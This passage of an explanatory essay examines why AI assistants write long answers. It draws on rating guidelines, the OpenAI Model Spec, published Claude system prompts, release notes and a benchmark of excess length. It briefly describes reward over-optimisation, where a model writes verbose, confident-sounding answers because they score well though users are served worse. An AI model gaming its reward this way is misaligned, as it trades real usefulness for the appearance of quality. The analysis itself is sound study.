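Still, even under the first prompt, the judges didn't simply choose the shorter answer. FORK's answers were 45% longer than the untrained model's, and GPT-5.4 rated them lower for conciseness (4.49 against 5.58) but higher for completeness and overall quality. Recommending the same three medicines four times in one reply is a fault even for readers with no special preference for short answers.

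Judges can also reach nearly opposite verdicts on the same answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judge models, working without a rubric, compared a model's answers from before and after it was trained on standard coverage rubrics. In medicine, both preferred the earlier answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the earlier answers in 1% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%. For writing tasks, both almost always preferred the later answers, so training on rubrics doesn't make answers worse in every field.

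Mahmoud and colleagues checked their judges against medical and science experts and found that the judges agreed with the experts about as well as experts agree with one another. But the check covered only whether an answer meets a single criterion, not which of two answers is better overall. The HealthBench criteria are better evidence that the longer medical answers are worse, because physicians wrote them, though a language model still applied them. To test whether people share the judges' preference for the shorter answers, doctors or patients could compare a sample of the same answers without being told to watch for padding or omissions.

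## Length and formatting in the assistants people use

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it warned that the model was often too verbose. It blamed trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and over-optimisation, a known problem with this kind of training. OpenAI and Anthropic now ask their assistants to be concise, but both were still correcting the length and layout of answers in 2026. Rating guidelines may contribute to the problem, but no one can trace a current assistant's long answers to them from the public evidence.

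OpenAI could see the labels, so its statement is good evidence that trainers' preferences made ChatGPT wordier. But it gave no figures and didn't say what it had told the trainers. Its instructions may have encouraged long answers, or trainers may have preferred them despite being told to avoid them. OpenAI's instructions for evaluating InstructGPT, published earlier that year, discouraged rambling. OpenAI also used "trainers" for both the people who ranked answers and the people who wrote example conversations, so long examples may have contributed too.

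Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An over-optimised model keeps earning more reward, even on new prompts, but a higher reward no longer means that users get what they want. Its answers improve early in training and then get worse. An overfitted model, by contrast, has memorised its training examples and does worse on new ones. One of Lambert's examples of over-optimisation is a model that writes verbose, confident-sounding answers because they score well. Training can amplify a small preference for length, so ChatGPT could have become verbose in this way even if its trainers' guideline was neutral.

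### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI introduced the Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave, in 2024. One default was "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits", which puts thoroughness first and then qualifies it. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asks for answers that are "lucid, succinct, and well-organized", with formatting used judiciously to help the user scan them. Under this version, the assistant should give longer answers on complicated or sensitive topics and for step-by-step advice, and shorter ones in casual chat and for simple factual questions.

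In the examples, the right amount of detail depends on the question. For the capital of France, the approved answer is a single sentence, and the rejected one describes French culture before naming Paris. For the number of piano tuners in Chicago, the approved answer gives an estimate followed by the assumptions behind it. The same estimate without an explanation counts as a violation. "Can I freeze cooked rice?" falls between the two, because the question is simple but the user also needs a few steps to do it safely.

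Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, which are instructions that Claude receives at the start of every conversation. Willison (2026) says in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that no other major lab does this for its chat products. In the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, published in *System Prompts*, Anthropic asks for focused, concise answers with only as much formatting as clarity requires. Claude should generally use lists only if the user asks for them or if the information would be unclear without them.

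In a passage about finishing tasks, the same prompt defines completeness as "about covering what was asked, not about length". Anthropic adds that a one-line answer can be complete if it addresses every part of the question. The two-sentence answer about rice would pass this test. Few published rating guidelines are this clear. A rater who had read such a definition would have less reason to treat the ten bullets as the standard.

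These documents describe what developers want, which may differ from what the models do. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, suggests that you can often read a system prompt as a list of things the model used to do before it was told not to. If so, Anthropic's rules against bullets suggest that training had led Claude to use too many of them. This is only an inference, because Anthropic may keep a rule in the prompt after the behaviour has stopped.

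### When Claude stopped using bullets

Changes between two recent prompts show how hard it is to control style this way. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic added a rule to the Claude Fable 5.1 prompt to keep answers "focused, brief, and concise". The Opus 4.7 prompt had a very similar rule, but the Fable 5 prompt did not.

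Anthropic relaxed the rule on lists at the same time. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares the old and new prompts, using a leaked copy of the new one. Fable 5 could use lists without being asked only when they were essential for clarity, and had to write reports and explanations without bullets. Fable 5.1 may use lists whenever they improve clarity. It should still avoid formatting in friendly or emotional chats, where Anthropic thinks formatting would seem too formal.

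Breunig thinks the older rule partly caused a fault in the prose of Fable 5 and Opus 5, which he says "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets". He means that they packed curt points into dense paragraphs. This is his opinion as a reader, and he doesn't measure the effect, but the fault is familiar. Removing the bullets from the six points about rice wouldn't restore the "because" and the "so" that connected them, but a developer who counted only bullets and headings would record an improvement.

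System prompts can also encourage more content. Instructions about web searches can do this indirectly, because a model that has searched more has more to report. Fable 5's prompt called for "comprehensive research with 5 or more tool calls" on complex tasks. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic replaced this with an instruction to use as many searches as a good answer needs, "and no more".

Even Anthropic's published prompts are incomplete. Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool that the published prompt doesn't mention, and the model described further instructions that Anthropic adds depending on which features are switched on. A model's account of its own instructions may be wrong, but Willison concludes that Anthropic has left out crucial parts. Anthropic says its updates to these prompts don't apply to the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software, so the same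 model may write differently there.

### Adjustments and controls

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record several attempts to adjust length and formatting since 2025:

| Date | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | GPT-4o | Uses more emojis |
| March 2025 | GPT-4o | Slightly more concise, with fewer emojis and less nested formatting, according to early testers |
| June 2025 | o4-mini | OpenAI withdraws an update meant to improve the length of answers |
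| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | Puts the most important information first more reliably |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer unnecessary caveats, then fewer teasing offers to say more |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses" |

OpenAI's 2022 complaint about ChatGPT therefore still applied to one of its main models in 2026. The press has also discussed the problem, for example in a Fast Company Middle East article on why models write so much.

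OpenAI withdrew the o4-mini update within a week because its monitoring tools detected more content flags. The company didn't say whether the update had made answers longer or shorter, or why the flags increased. But the episode suggests that changing the length of answers can affect other behaviour, as when a length penalty made a small Llama model more confident.

The notes don't include measurements of length or an explanation of how OpenAI made the changes. Shorter answers could come from new labels, a different reward, a changed system prompt or a combination of these.

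Users can also change some of this. In ChatGPT's personalisation settings, they can choose a base style and tone, and adjust warmth and the use of emojis. Claude users can save preferences about tone and formatting or choose a writing style. Anthropic also tells Claude to always comply when someone asks for no bullets or headings. These controls help people who know what they want and find the settings, while everyone else gets the default.

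### Measuring the extra text

The best comparison of answer length across assistants comes from Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*. They wrote 304 prompts that need only a very short reply and, for each one, the shortest reply they considered sufficient. The prompts include 60 unclear messages such as "help" or a row of emojis, 126 factual questions and 118 requests for a single line of code. They counted the characters in each answer beyond the length of the short reply. They then averaged each assistant's median for the three kinds of prompt to get its overall score.

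The table shows some of the results, in extra characters.

| Model | Overall | Unclear messages | Factual questions | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GLM-4.7 | 66 | 139 | 59 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 190 | 50 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 218 | 51 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 167 | 58 | 49 | 396 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 226 | 335 | 87 | 257 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285 | 284 | 130 | 442 |
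| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 333 | 231 | 125 | 644 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 426 | 235 | 303 | 741 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 540 | 391 | 196 | 1,033 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 |

When asked for the Git command that shows a project's status, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it, then added an explanation, sample output and several variations. When asked who discovered penicillin, DeepSeek V3.2 named Alexander Fleming and also covered his laboratory accident, the drug's development and the Nobel Prize. DeepSeek's additions were all on topic, so a conciseness rule in rating guidelines that targets repetition or rambling might not have discouraged them.

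Low scores don't necessarily indicate a fault. The Model Spec's approved answer, "Paris is the capital of France.", would score 26 excess characters against the one-word answer "Paris". GPT-5.2's typical excess on factual questions may therefore come from little more than answering in a full sentence. Borisov and colleagues also set their own standard for a sufficient answer and didn't test whether users agreed with it.

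GPT-3.5 Turbo did best, although OpenAI had called the original ChatGPT, which ran on a model from the same family, too verbose. OpenAI updated that family after the launch, and prompts this simple may not bring out the wordiness OpenAI was describing. Across the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones tended to write slightly more, but the correlation was only 0.21, which could easily be due to chance with so few models.

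Developers can greatly change the length of answers from one model version to the next. The excess length fell by 95% between GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.7, two models from the Chinese company Z.AI. Verbosity can also fall on one kind of prompt while rising on another. Between OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, the excess fell from about 396 characters to 21 on code but rose from 58 to 190 on unclear messages.

Borisov and colleagues tested the models through an API without adding a system prompt, so their results don't describe the products people use. Claude, for example, answered without Anthropic's instructions about brevity. The researchers left Markdown characters out of the count, so the scores don't directly measure bold text or headings. The newest models in the test date from late 2025, and OpenAI has since removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

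### Long reasoning, short answers

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning can be much longer than the answer. When Borisov and colleagues sent the message "1" to Olmo 3.1, an open reasoning model, it produced several hundred words of reasoning and then an eight-word reply. They left reasoning out of their counts wherever the provider reported it separately, because it isn't part of the answer.

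Their full table has 76 entries, including 14 models that they tested with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the visible answers were longer for six of these models and shorter for eight. The overall score changed by less than ten characters for nine of the 14, perhaps because some models ignore the setting. The largest changes went in both directions:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
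|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 476 | 281 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 426 | 215 |
| Qwen-Plus | 267 | 800 |

Reasoning before an answer therefore doesn't generally make the answer longer, at least for simple requests. But both versions of each model have had the same training, so the comparison can't show whether training a model to reason affects how it writes. Such training could help shorten answers. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec allowed a model without hidden reasoning to work through a hard problem in its visible answer, because avoiding errors mattered more than being direct. A model with hidden reasoning can keep that work out of its answer. In August 2026, OpenAI removed outdated guidance for older, non-reasoning models, probably including this passage.

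### Other reasons for long answers

Models may also learn to write long answers from the examples they imitate before preference training, especially if contractors wrote those examples under cues like Mercor's. If another language model wrote the examples, the new model can pick up that model's habits too. Readers can't tell from a long answer alone whether the assistant learned the length from examples or from preference labels.

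Developers sometimes ask for caveats directly. In the Opus 4.7 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to remind people that it isn't a lawyer or financial adviser when it gives legal or financial information, and to add a note about support when it answers factual questions about suicide. These instructions lengthen answers for reasons of safety or liability, although Anthropic asks Claude to keep caveats brief. In the rice example, the warning about *Bacillus cereus* might come from similar caution rather than from a rater's idea of completeness.

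Uncertainty may also lengthen answers. Borisov and colleagues cite Zhang, Das and Zhang (2025), who found that models often wrote more than necessary even when told to be concise. GPT-4 did this about half the time on some tasks. The wordier answers were often less accurate, and models tended to write them when they were less certain. Hard questions may cause both the uncertainty and the extra words, so this correlation doesn't show that uncertainty lengthens answers.

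Commercial incentives favour both longer and shorter answers. Developers who want to rank well on public leaderboards have a reason to lengthen answers because, as Lambert observes, Arena visitors prefer longer ones. Ending an answer with an offer to say more can also keep a conversation going, though OpenAI says in the Model Spec that questions to the user shouldn't merely serve that purpose. But longer answers cost more to generate, so a company that charges a flat subscription saves money by shortening them, while one that charges API customers by the token earns more from longer ones.

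System prompts probably don't cause Claude's long answers, since Anthropic mostly uses them to ask for brevity. They may matter more in other companies' products. When Borisov and colleagues sent Olmo the message "1", its reasoning mentioned a system prompt with an instruction to be concise, although they hadn't sent one. Providers may therefore add instructions that neither users nor researchers can see.

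### Can anyone blame the guidelines?

The clearest public link between written instructions and the training of OpenAI's current models is the Model Spec, which asks for succinct answers. In its post about the update that made its model flatter people, OpenAI says the reward signals it considers during training include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec. The request for succinct answers may therefore affect the reward. But OpenAI doesn't publish the weight of each signal, and users' liking for fuller answers could easily outweigh that request.

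There is also a hint of pressure toward longer answers. In June 2025, OpenAI reported that expert reviewers had rated its o3-pro model above o3 for clarity, comprehensiveness, instruction-following and accuracy. The reviewers were therefore explicitly judging comprehensiveness, as they would under a guideline that asks for completeness. But they were evaluating a finished model, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it trains on ratings like these or whether the reviewers also scored conciseness.

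A model's reasoning sometimes suggests how a general instruction can lead to extra text. When DeepSeek V3.2 received only the message "1", it considered asking what the user meant. It then wrote, "Since the instruction is to be helpful, I'll assume the user wants information", and gave a short account of the number one. A rater might also take "helpful" to mean "informative". However, a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its answer, and DeepSeek could have learned this idea of helpfulness from many kinds of training data.

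Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote more than three times as much excess text as Claude Opus 4.5, though both are Anthropic models. Different rating guidelines could be part of the explanation, but Anthropic hasn't published the guidelines it used. If it used the same one for both models, something else must explain the gap, such as the size of the model or the examples it learned from.

The evidence that raters' preferences made the original ChatGPT's answers longer is fairly strong, because OpenAI itself gave that explanation. The evidence that the wording of rating guidelines has this effect is much weaker, and for any particular assistant in use today it is mostly circumstantial. Much stronger evidence would come from randomly assigning raters different guidelines, training an assistant on each set of ratings, and comparing the assistants' answers. OpenAI and Anthropic could run such a test, but neither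 has published one.
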